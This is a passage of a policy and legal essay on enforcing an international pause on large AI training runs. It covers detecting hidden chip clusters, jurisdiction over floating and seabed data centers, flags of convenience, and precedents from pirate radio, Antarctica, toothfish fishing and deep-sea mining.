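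The argument from scarce talent also weakens over time. Former employees can teach others, and AI conferences already draw far more people than the leading firms have technical staff. Monitoring known specialists might have identified Khan, but would probably have missed Masami Tsuchiya, the young chemist who led Aum's sarin work after leaving graduate school. Offering specialists jobs may work better than monitoring them. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, and Scher and colleagues suggest similar support for AI researchers who lose their jobs because of a pause.

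Early in a pause, a secret group probably could not reach the frontier unless public models were already close to it. Whether that remains true depends on how well the research ban works.

### Ways to search, and their privacy costs

Sales records are the best place to start. Manufacturers and distributors know who bought most AI chips in recent years, and investigators can compare their records with the clusters that owners declare. Scher and colleagues rate this method as very useful for finding domestic clusters of 1,000 or more chips, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer, whose chips may have passed through several resellers. They estimate that smugglers have moved between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and the official records for those chips are likely to be wrong. Police could find some of the buyers by posing as black-market sellers.

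The loss of privacy is modest while the records cover only expensive data center hardware. It would grow sharply if the threshold fell far enough to include gaming cards, because the government would hold a list of millions of people who had done nothing suspicious.

Financial tracing can connect buyers that look unrelated. Aum bought chemicals through front companies, and a bank might have noticed that the same people controlled them. But a $500,000 purchase of 16 H100s looks like normal business spending, and $7,000 of rented computing would attract no attention. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal 2023, so more reports could make the useful ones harder to find. Bank records also reveal a person's politics, health and friendships, so a broad search of them is very intrusive.

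Ansari describes a proposal for a narrower check, in which cloud companies would count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total nears a legal threshold, without reading the customer's code or data. Software can also recognize AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It was 95 percent accurate in tests on ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

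Interviews can find what records miss, because a data center needs electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers as well as researchers. Scher and colleagues consider them very useful down to about 100 chips, but a group with 16 chips may need no outside help. The draft would also have American and Chinese officials question researchers and monitor their employment, with the researcher's own government allowed to sit in. This would seriously burden people not suspected of any crime. In a country without independent courts, the government could easily use a list of AI researchers and their employers to control critics. The draft acknowledges that governments could abuse these powers and suggests narrow legal authority, transparency and international oversight. A time limit on keeping interview records would also help.

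Relying on whistleblowers requires the least surveillance, because they already have the information. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as only somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory, but very useful to foreign governments, at every cluster size from 16 chips up. A government cannot search homes or seize records in another country, so an insider may be its only source. The main privacy harm is to people whom an informant falsely accuses, and investigators can reduce it by seeking other evidence before they search anyone's home.

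Small, committed groups produce few informants. Aum killed members who tried to leave, and in a group of five friends who believe in their project, there may never be anyone who wants to report it. Rewards and offers of asylum work better on people with looser ties to the group, such as a reseller who wonders why a customer without a business keeps buying chips.

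## Ships and platforms at sea

A company that cannot hide its chips on land could load them onto a ship and run them far from any coast. The high seas cover a little under half of the planet and belong to no state. Ships there are mainly subject to the law of the state where they are registered (the flag state), and owners can choose from many flag states. A coastal state has more power over ships closer to its shore, and nearly full power over ships in its ports.

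### What companies are building

Few data centers operate at sea, and most of the planned ones would sit in port or close to the coast. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found only one company that runs underwater data centers commercially, China's Highlander. Its partly submerged Shanghai site cost $226 million, according to Fortune (2026). Marine Link reported that a floating prototype in Stockton, California, operated at 10 to 12 megawatts (MW). The shipping line Mitsui O.S.K. and a Turkish-owned partner plan to put a data center of up to 73 MW on a 120-meter ship (Tom's Hardware's *Japanese shipping company partners with Turkish outfit*). ABS (2026), an American body that certifies ships, has given preliminary approval to Samsung Heavy Industries' designs for 50 MW and 200 MW.

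Companies that want to work in the open ocean are starting much smaller. Panthalassa, an Oregon startup, has built a steel buoy that makes electricity from waves and uses it to run AI chips on board. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) describes a similar plan by Mocean Energy, a Scottish company.

Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 150 MW, including power for their servers and network switches. The table uses that ratio, 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip, to show roughly how many H100s each project could power.

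| Project | Status | Power | H100s it could run | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlander, Shanghai | Operating | 2.3 MW, with 24 MW planned | 1,500, then 16,000 | China |
| Stockton | Prototype | 10–12 MW | 7,000–8,000 | United States |
| Mitsui O.S.K. and Kinetics | Planned for 2027 | 20–73 MW | 13,000–49,000 | Moored ship |
| Samsung Heavy Industries | Designs | 50 MW and 200 MW | 33,000 and 133,000 | No site chosen |
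| Panthalassa Ocean-3 | Final checks before launch | 30 kW | 20 | Northern Pacific |
| Panthalassa Ocean-4 | Planned for 2027 | 200 kW | 130 | Open ocean |
| Mocean, one unit | Planned | 500 kW | 330 | Far offshore |

The Mitsui ship at full power could exceed the pause's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six hours. A single Ocean-3 would need about nineteen months, but its roughly twenty chips would still be more than the sixteen that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

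The vessel would add little to the cost. *Computing at Sea* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, 2026) estimates that a 1 MW floating module would cost $3 million, excluding cables. Filling it with H100s at the 2025 price would cost about $21 million.

### Who may act in each zone

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), adopted in 1982, has 172 parties. The United States is not one of them, but it accepts most of the rules as customary law. The convention divides the sea by distance from the coast, measured in nautical miles of 1.85 kilometers.

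| Zone | Distance from the coast | Who may act against a moored platform | Who may act against a moving foreign ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | None | Coastal state | Coastal state |
| Territorial sea | Up to 12 miles | Coastal state | Coastal state, with limits while the ship is passing through |
| Exclusive economic zone | Up to 200 miles | Coastal state | Flag state, with exceptions such as fishing and pollution |
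| High seas | Beyond that | Probably the state that registers or deploys it | Flag state, with a few exceptions |

A coastal state has sovereignty over its territorial sea, so its pause law would apply there in full. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, but passage must be continuous and quick, so a ship that anchors for a month to train a model would not qualify.

A coastal state's authority over a data center in its exclusive economic zone depends on whether the data center is an installation or a ship. Article 56 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the coastal state jurisdiction over installations in the zone. Article 60 adds an exclusive right to authorize and regulate those built for economic purposes, which should cover commercial computing. A foreign ship in the same waters keeps its freedom of navigation and is mainly under the jurisdiction of its flag state.

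UNCLOS defines neither "ship" nor "installation". McDonough Monroy (2023), in *Floating Sovereign Tech Island Paradises*, suggests that a computing barge could count as a ship if it can propel itself. The barges he analyzed were advertised by Del Complex, an artist's fictional company, but a real operator could fit an engine to its barge and make the same argument. The coastal state could reply that a vessel anchored for a year to run computers is an installation for as long as it stays. A pause treaty should adopt that reading explicitly, because operators will otherwise choose whichever classification suits them.

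A coastal state that overestimates its legal powers may lose in its own courts. Finland prosecuted officers of the *Eagle S*, a tanker accused of dragging its anchor across undersea cables in December 2024. The Helsinki District Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, because the ship flew the Cook Islands flag and the damage occurred in Finland's economic zone, Lloyd's List reported. Prosecutors appealed.

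On the high seas, Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over its ships except where a treaty provides otherwise. Article 94 requires the flag state to exercise that jurisdiction effectively. Article 110 lets a warship board a foreign ship without permission only on reasonable suspicion of a few things, including piracy, slave trading, unauthorized broadcasting and having no nationality. Training an AI model is not one of them. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation.

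McDonough Monroy concludes that any state could enforce its laws on a stateless computing platform. That goes further than Article 110, which allows a warship only to board and investigate. American courts have convicted drug smugglers caught on stateless ships, but other governments want some further connection before they seize a ship or try its crew.

### Flags of convenience

Each state sets its own conditions for registering ships, and some states welcome foreign owners. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity. Companies based in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries. Owners choose these "flags of convenience" for lower taxes, cheaper crews and quick service. The owner of a floating data center could choose a state's flag because that state had not joined the pause.

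Article 91 of UNCLOS requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but it doesn't define the link and sets no consequence for its absence. A 1950s draft of the rule would have let other states refuse to recognize a ship's nationality if the link was missing, but governments removed that provision in 1958.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea relied partly on this history in *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* (1999). Guinea had arrested a tanker that was selling fuel to fishing boats off its coast, and argued that the tanker had no genuine link with its flag state, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The tribunal held that the genuine-link requirement exists to make flag states supervise their ships better, not to let other states challenge a registration, and repeated this view in *M/V Virginia G* (2014).

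The courts' caution has a practical basis, since no merchant ship could rely on its registration if every navy could decide for itself whether a flag was genuine. But the remaining remedy is weak. Under Article 94(6), a state that believes a ship is badly supervised may report it to the flag state, which must investigate and, "if appropriate", act. A 1986 treaty that would have defined the link between a ship and its flag state more fully has never taken effect because too few states joined.

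Parties to a pause could enforce it more effectively through ship registries than through courts. They could agree to deregister any ship used for forbidden training and press non-parties to do the same. A ship that loses its registration and does not get another is stateless, so a warship may board it. States have deregistered ships tied to North Korea under UN sanctions, although some owners registered them elsewhere or used a false flag.

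### How governments closed the pirate radio stations

Governments have already dealt with businesses that moved offshore to escape a licensing law. In the 1950s most of Western Europe had only state broadcasters or a few licensed ones, and in Britain the BBC had a monopoly on radio. Entrepreneurs put transmitters on ships just outside the territorial sea, then three miles wide in Britain, and sold advertising. The first station appeared in 1958. By the mid-1960s as many as eleven were broadcasting from ships and platforms off northern Europe, according to Robertson's *The Suppression of Pirate Radio Broadcasting*.

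Radio Caroline, the best known of the pirate radio stations, began broadcasting at Easter 1964 from a ship under the Panamanian flag. British police could not lawfully board the ship without Panama's consent. The British government complained that the pirate stations used frequencies assigned to other countries and ignored copyright, but millions of people listened to them.

A 1965 Council of Europe agreement let states act against offshore broadcasters without boarding their ships or relying on the countries whose flags the ships flew. Each party had to punish its own nationals for running a station at sea, and anyone on its territory who knowingly helped one by supplying or repairing equipment, delivering food or fuel, carrying staff, producing programs or ordering advertisements.

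Britain put this into law with the Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967, which set a maximum penalty of two years in prison. Every British pirate station except Caroline had closed by the time the Act took effect, at midnight on 14 August. Six weeks later the BBC started a pop station, Radio 1, and hired several of the pirates' presenters, so listeners had less reason to miss the old stations.

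Caroline survived by moving its office and supply line to the Netherlands, which had not yet passed a similar law. In March 1968 a Dutch company that supplied its two ships towed them both into Amsterdam over unpaid bills. The station came back in the 1970s. The Dutch outlawed support for the pirates in 1974, and the largest Dutch pirate station, Radio Veronica, closed the day before the law took effect. Caroline's ship sank in 1980. In August 1989 Dutch officials, with British officials present, boarded a later Caroline ship on the high seas and removed its equipment. The ship's Panamanian registration had apparently lapsed.

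UNCLOS added a direct power in Article 109. Five kinds of state may prosecute someone who broadcasts without authority from the high seas:

- the ship's flag state
- the state where an installation is registered
- the broadcaster's own state
- any state where people can receive the broadcast
- any state whose authorized radio it disrupts

Any of these states may also arrest the people and the ship and seize the transmitter. UNCLOS took effect only in 1994, when few pirate broadcasters were left, so their decline was mostly due to the laws against helping them.

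### An Article 109 for AI training

The offenses for helping pirate radio stations would transfer easily to AI. A floating data center needs chips, spare parts, engineers and money from land, and the treaty clause proposed earlier already makes it an offense to knowingly provide them. But pirate stations earned their money from advertisers in the countries that banned them, whereas a training ship could operate for years on money from investors in a country outside the treaty. A single country that doesn't join can also undermine the scheme, as the Netherlands did until 1974.

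The power to board is harder to copy, because nobody receives a training run. A radio station announces itself to anyone with a receiver, while a ship full of chips may look like any other, and the model affects other countries only after someone uses it. An equivalent article would therefore need different connections, along these lines:

> Parties shall cooperate to suppress restricted activity on ships and installations on the high seas. The flag state, an installation's state of registry and the state of nationality may prosecute any person engaged in that activity. So may any Party from whose territory someone owns, funds, supplies or remotely operates the chips. A Party with this jurisdiction may, on reasonable suspicion, board another Party's ship or installation, arrest those engaged in the activity, and seize the chips and stored models. It shall notify the flag state or state of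 registry at once.

The list in paragraph 2 covers most realistic projects. Advocates of a pause might want it to include every party, since they believe superintelligence would endanger everyone. That would be simpler, but it would let a navy with no connection to a project stop merchant ships on suspicion. States with large ship registries would resist, as would many that depend on trade.

Parties still could not board a ship flying a non-party's flag on the high seas to enforce the pause unless the flag state agreed. Writing the article into UNCLOS would not change that, because an amendment applies only to the states that ratify it.

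### Sealand and its data haven

Roy Bates, a former British army major, tried to escape the flag system altogether. In 1966 a court fined him for running a radio station from a disused wartime fort that turned out to be inside British waters. He then took over another fort, Roughs Tower, about six and a half miles off Suffolk, and in September 1967 declared it the independent Principality of Sealand.

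In 1968 someone on the fort fired warning shots when workmen came to service a nearby buoy. British prosecutors charged Bates and his son with firearms offenses. A judge in Chelmsford dismissed the case because the fort lay outside the three-mile territorial sea and the firearms statute did not apply there. Sealand has presented this ever since as recognition of its independence, but the judge only interpreted one statute, and Parliament could have written one that applied farther out.

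Britain extended its territorial sea to twelve miles in 1987, which put Sealand's fort inside it. Sealand also has no territorial sea of its own under UNCLOS, because Article 121 defines an island as a "naturally formed" area of land and Article 60(8) denies artificial islands a territorial sea. No state recognizes Sealand, as McDonough Monroy notes.

In 2000 a group of American technologists rented space on the fort for HavenCo, a "data haven" that would host almost anything except spam, hacking and child pornography. They hoped to attract customers who wanted to be beyond the reach of governments, but got only about a dozen, mostly gambling sites. The internet link was slow and unreliable, all supplies had to come from shore, and the founders fell out with one another and with the Bates family. The family rejected a plan to stream films without permission because it feared trouble with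 other countries. One founder, Ryan Lackey, left in 2002, and the service went offline in 2008.

No government had to raid HavenCo. Most customers did not need a fort, because ordinary hosting companies in tolerant countries were cheaper and faster. An AI company would probably not need a platform either, because a non-party with reliable electricity can offer everything a platform does, plus police protection.

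### Boarding with consent

Navies have developed ways to get a flag state's permission to board quickly, prompted by an incident in December 2002. Spanish marines boarded the *So San* in the Arabian Sea at the request of the United States. The ship flew no flag and had its name painted over, so it looked stateless and the marines could lawfully board it. They found fifteen Scud missiles from North Korea under sacks of cement. Yemen said it had bought them, and the United States let the ship go two days later because no rule of international law forbade the sale, which left no legal ground for keeping the cargo.

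President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003. More than 100 states, but not China, have since promised to help intercept weapons of mass destruction. Members agree to search their own ships and to "seriously consider" letting other members search them. The initiative is not a treaty and creates no new power to board ships.

The United States also signed boarding agreements with eleven flag states, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. When an American warship suspects that a ship is carrying such weapons or related materials, it contacts the registry. Liberia and Panama have two hours to answer, and the Marshall Islands has four. After that, the United States may treat silence as consent. The flag state keeps the first right to prosecute.

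A 2005 protocol to the convention on unlawful acts at sea extends a weaker version to more countries. It makes transporting certain weapons a crime and normally requires the flag state's express permission for a boarding. A state may declare in advance that failing to reply within four hours will count as consent.

None of these arrangements covers AI chips, but negotiators could copy the procedure and change the list of goods. They would also have to make the training itself illegal, or a boarding party could find that it has no legal grounds to seize the cargo, like the marines on the *So San*. Speed would remain a problem, because a warship might need several days to reach a ship that can exceed the training limit in six hours. Boarding would work better against small clusters, or as a way to check ships before they start training.

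### Waiting for the ship in port

Fisheries officials face a similar problem with boats that fish illegally under a lax flag, and they often wait for the boat to come into port. A port is part of a state's territory, so the state needs nobody's consent to inspect a ship there or turn it away. The Port State Measures Agreement of 2009, in force since 2016, requires its parties to use these powers against illegal fishing. Foreign fishing vessels must ask permission before they arrive. Given enough proof of illegal fishing, the state must refuse entry or admit the vessel only for inspection. It may not let the vessel land fish, refuel, resupply or undergo repairs, unless the crew's safety is at stake.

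A pause could apply the same rule to ships that carry more than sixteen H100s, and to the supply boats that serve them. The rule would hurt large clusters most, because training hardware breaks often. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, which used 16,384 H100s and was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A crew with spare parts can fix many of these faults at sea, but without access to a port it eventually runs out.

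Countries that do not take part are again the weakness. Fishing boats look for ports with few inspections, and a data ship would need only one willing port within range. Unlike a fishing boat, which has to land its catch, a data ship can also send its finished model ashore by satellite.

### Hiding a cluster on the seabed

A state that wanted to cheat could put chips on the seabed in its own territorial waters, where foreign police may not go. Teague and colleagues found that power and cooling would be manageable for a cluster of 100,000 H100s there, but repairs would be extremely difficult because someone must physically clean or replace faulty network parts. The operator would need many spare connections and would still lose a lot of time. Sealed capsules still appeal to engineers because the servers inside can fail less often. In Microsoft's two-year test off Orkney, servers failed at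 about an eighth of the rate of similar ones on land, but nobody could repair those that did fail until a ship lifted the capsule out.

Once the cluster was running, other countries would have trouble finding it. In a current faster than about 0.17 meters a second, its heat would be indistinguishable from normal variation in sea temperature. A floating microphone could pick up the hum of its transformers only from within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers. The territorial sea is 22 kilometers wide, so most of that listening would take place in the suspect's own waters. Ships and wind farms make the same hum.

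Construction is much easier to see. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues recommend watching those countries' shipyards and the cable-laying ships, and they recommend that the treaty include a right to place listening devices. They think a disguised building or a mine on land is a more likely hiding place. That seems right, because ordinary trucks can deliver the equipment and technicians can reach it.

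### From the factory to the open ocean

Panthalassa's Ocean-3 node shows how the rules apply together, though nothing suggests the company wants to train forbidden models. Panthalassa (2026) says its nodes will run finished models and send the answers to land by satellite. Hindustan Times' *A Wave-Powered Data Center Will Soon Be Bobbing Around in the Pacific* describes the node as 170 feet long and self-steering, with no anchor or cable, but does not name a flag state.

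The United States has complete control over the nodes before they go to sea. The company is building them at a factory in Vancouver, Washington (KNKX's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026)), and Ocean-3 was in port at Everett for its last checks. Under a pause, inspectors could count the chips there, seal monitoring equipment to them and refuse to let a node leave without it.

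If the node drifted into Canada's economic zone, Canada could object even if the node counts as a ship. Article 56 gives a coastal state sovereign rights over producing energy "from the water, currents and winds" in its zone, and that is how the node powers its chips. Canada could use those rights to demand a permit for the power plant. It is less certain that Canada could also regulate the computing.

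The Ocean-3 node needs a flag on the high seas, but getting one may be difficult. In *Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a floating home was not a "vessel" because a reasonable observer would not think it was designed to carry people or goods over water. Ocean-3 moves under its own power but is not meant for transport, so it may not be a vessel either. If it is an installation instead, UNCLOS has no clear rule for who controls it on the high seas. A pause treaty should therefore require parties to register every floating computer above the chip limit, whatever its legal category.

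The node carries no crew, so the people who control it work on land, perhaps in a different country from the flag state. Halog argues in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres* that a flag state cannot meet its Article 94 duties to a crewless ship without authority over its control center, and may struggle to get that authority. But control from land also makes a pause easier to enforce in one respect, because the state that hosts the center can order the staff there to shut down the chips without sending a ship.

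If the company then moved the node to the Liberian flag, the American boarding agreement with Liberia would not apply, because it covers only weapons. The United States could still prosecute the American company and its staff in Oregon, and stop the next node at the factory. It would lose those options if a foreign company owned the node, built and serviced it in a non-party country, controlled it from there and flew that country's flag. The parties could still refuse to sell the company chips, satellite links and insurance, but their navies could not lawfully board the node without the flag state's consent.

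## Antarctica and the deep seabed

No state has generally recognized sovereignty over Antarctica or over the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, so neither place has a police force that everyone accepts. Governments still regulate what private parties do there. In Antarctica, each state mostly controls its own nationals and expeditions that leave from its territory. On the deep seabed, a mining company must have a state sponsor it.

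### Frozen claims and open doors

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Some of the claims overlap, and other countries do not recognize them. The United States and Russia maintain a basis for claims of their own (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set the dispute aside. Under Article IV, nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new one (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *The Antarctic Treaty*).

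A state that enforces its laws against foreigners in the part of Antarctica it claims reopens the dispute over that claim. In 2008 an Australian court ordered a Japanese company to stop whaling off the sector Australia claims. The company kept whaling, so in 2015 the court fined it A$1 million. Japan does not recognize Australia's claim.

*The Antarctic Treaty* relies on inspection. Under Article VII, every station and installation must be "open at all times to inspection". Each of the 29 consultative parties, the states that vote in treaty meetings, can send its own nationals as observers without permission from the state that runs the station. Observers may also inspect ships and aircraft loading or unloading in Antarctica. By comparison, challenge inspections under the MIRI draft need a decision by the Executive Council, and the host has 24 hours to open the site.

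Governments rarely use their right to inspect. They have sent roughly sixty inspection missions since 1963, or about one a year, to a continent with some seventy research stations. An American team visited three stations in February 2020. Even if most missions cover several stations, many stations go a decade or more without a visit. Sixteen H100s could reach the pause's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, and would need about 24 kilowatts with their supporting equipment. They would not look out of place, since the IceCube neutrino observatory already has more than a hundred servers at the South Pole.

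The treaty gives less detail about who may prosecute. Under Article VIII, inspectors, exchange scientists and their staff are subject only to their own country's jurisdiction for what they do in the course of their work. Governments could not agree on a rule for anyone else, such as a tourist or a contractor's mechanic, so the article only requires them to consult one another if they disagree. In practice, most states apply their criminal law to their own nationals but not to those of other countries.

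Article X of the Antarctic Treaty requires each party to make "appropriate efforts" to see that no one acts in Antarctica against the treaty's principles or purposes. "No one" includes people from countries outside the treaty, so the article is broader than any of the weapons clauses discussed earlier. But it does not list the efforts or give anyone the power to arrest, and a government can send a letter of protest and claim to have complied.

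### How a mining ban reaches a private expedition

In 1988 governments finished a convention to regulate mining in Antarctica. It could not take effect unless every claimant state joined, and Australia and France refused. In 1991 the parties instead adopted the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, known as the Madrid Protocol. Article 7 bans mining in one sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The ban did not close any existing mines, because no company had one in Antarctica.

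The ban has no expiry date. Until 2048 the consultative parties can change the protocol only unanimously, according to the explanatory notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013). After that, lifting the ban would still require ratification by three quarters of the consultative parties, including all those that held that status when the protocol was signed, according to *Introducing the Protocol* by the campaign group ASOC. A binding system for regulating mining would also have to be in force. But if the parties agree to an amendment after 2048 and it has not taken effect within three years, any of them may withdraw from the protocol.

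A pause could use similar rules to stop its members from lifting the compute limit in a moment of rivalry. But requiring unanimity would also make the limit hard to tighten, and it has to fall as training methods improve, so raising and lowering it need different voting rules.

Under the Antarctic Treaty, each party must give advance notice of expeditions by its nationals or ships, and of any expedition organized in or leaving from its territory. *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* applies its environmental rules to all activities that require this notice, including tourism and other "non-governmental activities". The parties must pass laws to enforce those rules.

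Under Britain's Antarctic Act 1994, anyone on a British expedition needs a permit. An expedition is British if its members organize it in the United Kingdom or make their final departure for Antarctica from there. A Brazilian who joins one therefore needs a British permit, unless another treaty party has already authorized the trip. Going without a permit can lead to up to two years in prison. The 2012 version of Australia's Antarctic Treaty (Environment Protection) Act 1980 adds civil penalties, including for people who help someone else break the rules.

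An expedition could escape all these laws if people from non-party states organized it in a non-party state and left from there. That seldom happens because almost everyone reaches Antarctica through Argentina, Chile, Australia, New Zealand or South Africa, all of which are parties. The permit system depends on these departure points much as chip controls depend on the few companies that can make advanced chips.

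The parties have had less success with liability. In 2005 they adopted Annex VI to the protocol, under which an operator that causes an environmental emergency and fails to respond must pay for the response. The annex cannot take effect until all 28 states that were then consultative parties approve it. It was still not in force by September 2026, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*.

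### The *Berserk*

In February 2011 the Norwegian yacht *Berserk* disappeared in a storm in the Ross Sea with three men aboard. Its skipper, Jarle Andhøy, was ashore with another crew member, riding quad bikes toward the South Pole. He had sailed from New Zealand without giving Norway the notice its Antarctic regulations require.

Norway could punish Andhøy because he was Norwegian, without discussing who owns the Ross Sea coast, which New Zealand claims. But it acted only after the yacht was lost, and the fine was about 25,000 kroner ($4,500). In January 2012 he again left New Zealand for Antarctica without permission, in another yacht. Port officials had the best chance of stopping either voyage. Officials enforcing a pause would likewise do better to check for permits before chips leave a party's territory than to prosecute the owner afterwards.

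### Toothfish

Unlike Andhøy, who wanted adventure, the people who fished for toothfish wanted money. Restaurants sell the fish as Chilean sea bass, and a full hold can be worth millions of dollars. CCAMLR, a commission set up under a 1980 convention, limits the catch in Antarctic waters. It estimated that illegal boats took about 33,000 tonnes in the 1996–97 season. Many of them flew the flags of countries outside the convention, and their owners used shell companies to hide their identities.

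Patrols could do little to foreign ships on the high seas. In January 2015 a New Zealand navy ship found three boats using banned nets and tried to board two of them. The crews refused, and the navy did not force its way aboard.

Closing the market to illegally caught toothfish worked better. Since 2000, CCAMLR has required every shipment of toothfish to carry a catch document showing which ship caught the fish and where. The ship's flag state must validate the document, and customs officers in member countries, including the United States, Japan and the EU states, turn away fish without one. By 2009–10 the estimated illegal catch had fallen below 2,000 tonnes, though better patrols and port inspections also contributed. The estimates became less reliable as poachers switched to gillnets, and the commission then stopped making them because it could not estimate how much the nets caught.

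A pause could require a similar document for each AI model, in which inspectors certify how much computation went into it. Cloud companies in party states would refuse to run a model without one. This would hurt a laboratory that wanted customers, but unlike a poacher, who has to sell his fish, a laboratory can use its model privately.

Spain pursued the owners, many of whom lived in Galicia. A 2014 reform let the government fine Spaniards involved in illegal fishing under foreign flags, and in March 2016 it fined companies and people linked to one family business, Vidal Armadores, about €17.8 million. A criminal case against members of the family failed in December 2016, when the Spanish Supreme Court ruled that the country's courts had no jurisdiction over the alleged offenses because the fishing took place in international waters. Spain could fine this conduct but couldn't prosecute it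 only because the legislature had extended the reach of its administrative law and not its criminal law. A pause statute should extend both administrative and criminal law to violations outside the country's territory.

### Two American courts, five weeks apart

American judges have disagreed about whether a place without a sovereign counts as foreign. The first case, *Environmental Defense Fund v. Massey*, concerned the National Science Foundation's plan to burn food waste at McMurdo Station, the main US base in Antarctica. An environmental group argued that the agency first had to study the effects, as the National Environmental Policy Act requires for major federal actions. On 29 January 1993, a federal appeals court in Washington agreed, reasoning that officials had made the decision in the United States and that no foreign government had laws in Antarctica that the Act could conflict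 with.

In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the US Supreme Court rejected a negligence suit against the government by the widow of a carpenter who had worked for a contractor at McMurdo Station in Antarctica and died in a crevasse. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows such suits, excludes claims that arise in "a foreign country". The Court held that Antarctica is one for this purpose, even though it has no government, and added that American statutes presumably do not apply there unless Congress says so.

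The cases involved different statutes, so the second did not overrule the first. But the Supreme Court has since strengthened the presumption in decisions such as *Morrison* and *RJR Nabisco*, and *Smith* is now the safer guide. A pause statute that covered training "in the United States and foreign countries" would invite the same argument, so Congress should name Antarctica, the high seas and outer space.

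### A sponsor for every seabed miner

UNCLOS calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area" and declares its minerals the common heritage of mankind. No state may claim any part of the Area. The International Seabed Authority awards contracts to explore for the minerals and eventually mine them. Its powers cover only minerals, so it could not regulate a data center on the same seabed.

A private company can obtain a contract only if the state whose nationality it holds is a party to the convention and sponsors it. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it as well. No state has to sponsor a company. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), explains that the purpose of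 sponsorship is to make some state responsible for applying the convention to each company through national law.

The sponsoring state has a duty of due diligence, which the judges described as an obligation "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". It does not have to guarantee that the company will behave. The required effort rises with the risk of the activity and can change with new scientific knowledge. The state must pass and enforce laws, and a contract with the company is not enough. If the state has done all this and the company still causes damage, the state is not liable. The judges recognized that a victim might then go uncompensated if the company could not pay, and suggested a trust fund for such cases.

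Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, prompted the request for the opinion because it feared it could not afford the liability. Some governments hoped poorer sponsors would face a lower standard. The Chamber applied the same standard to all sponsors, except that a state's capabilities affect how it applies the precautionary approach. It reasoned that if standards varied, companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries in poor ones to escape strict supervision, and sponsoring states "of convenience" would spread as flags of convenience had at sea. Poisel (2012), in *Deep Seabed Mining*, reads the opinion as setting the highest standard of diligence for every sponsor, rich or poor.

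Small states must meet the same standard as large ones but may lack the staff to do so. The second half of the sponsorship rule was supposed to help by also requiring sponsorship from the state that controls the company. But in practice the Authority has accepted a company's incorporation in the sponsoring state as sufficient evidence of control. A parent company in a rich country can therefore own the contractor outright without its own government having to sponsor it.

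### The Metals Company turns to American law

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, did that. It wants to collect polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, from the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific. It owns two contractors, neither of them sponsored by Canada. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML). Each has a contract to explore about 75,000 square kilometers, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*.

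Exploration does not include commercial mining, and the Authority has been drafting mining rules since 2014. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish them, but the Authority missed the deadline. Around 40 states have called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause on deep-sea mining, because scientists know little about life on the ocean floor. *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (Koch, 2026) reports that the Authority's Council, its executive body, met in March 2026 without approving any mining or settling questions such as liability and the sharing of profits.

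The United States never joined UNCLOS, and it regards seabed mining in international waters as a freedom of the high seas. Its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the government license American citizens and companies to mine there. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up these licenses, and The Metals Company applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) through an American subsidiary. The subsidiary has since asked for areas that overlap substantially with the two contractors' areas, so the company has been pursuing the same nodules under two legal systems.

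| Date | Under American law | At the Seabed Authority |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The subsidiary applies to mine about 25,000 km² | |
| July 2025 | | The Council orders an inquiry into contractors that may be breaking their contracts |
| January 2026 | NOAA lets companies apply to explore and mine at once; the subsidiary applies for about 65,000 km² | NORI asks to extend its contract |
| March 2026 | NOAA finds the application in substantial compliance | The Authority questions NORI and TOML |
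| May 2026 | NOAA certifies an application to explore a further 122,000 km² | |
| June 2026 | | NORI and TOML sue the Authority |
| July 2026 | | The Chamber issues its first orders; the Council extends NORI's contract by five years |
| November 2026 | NOAA postpones its decision on certifying the mining application to mid-December | |

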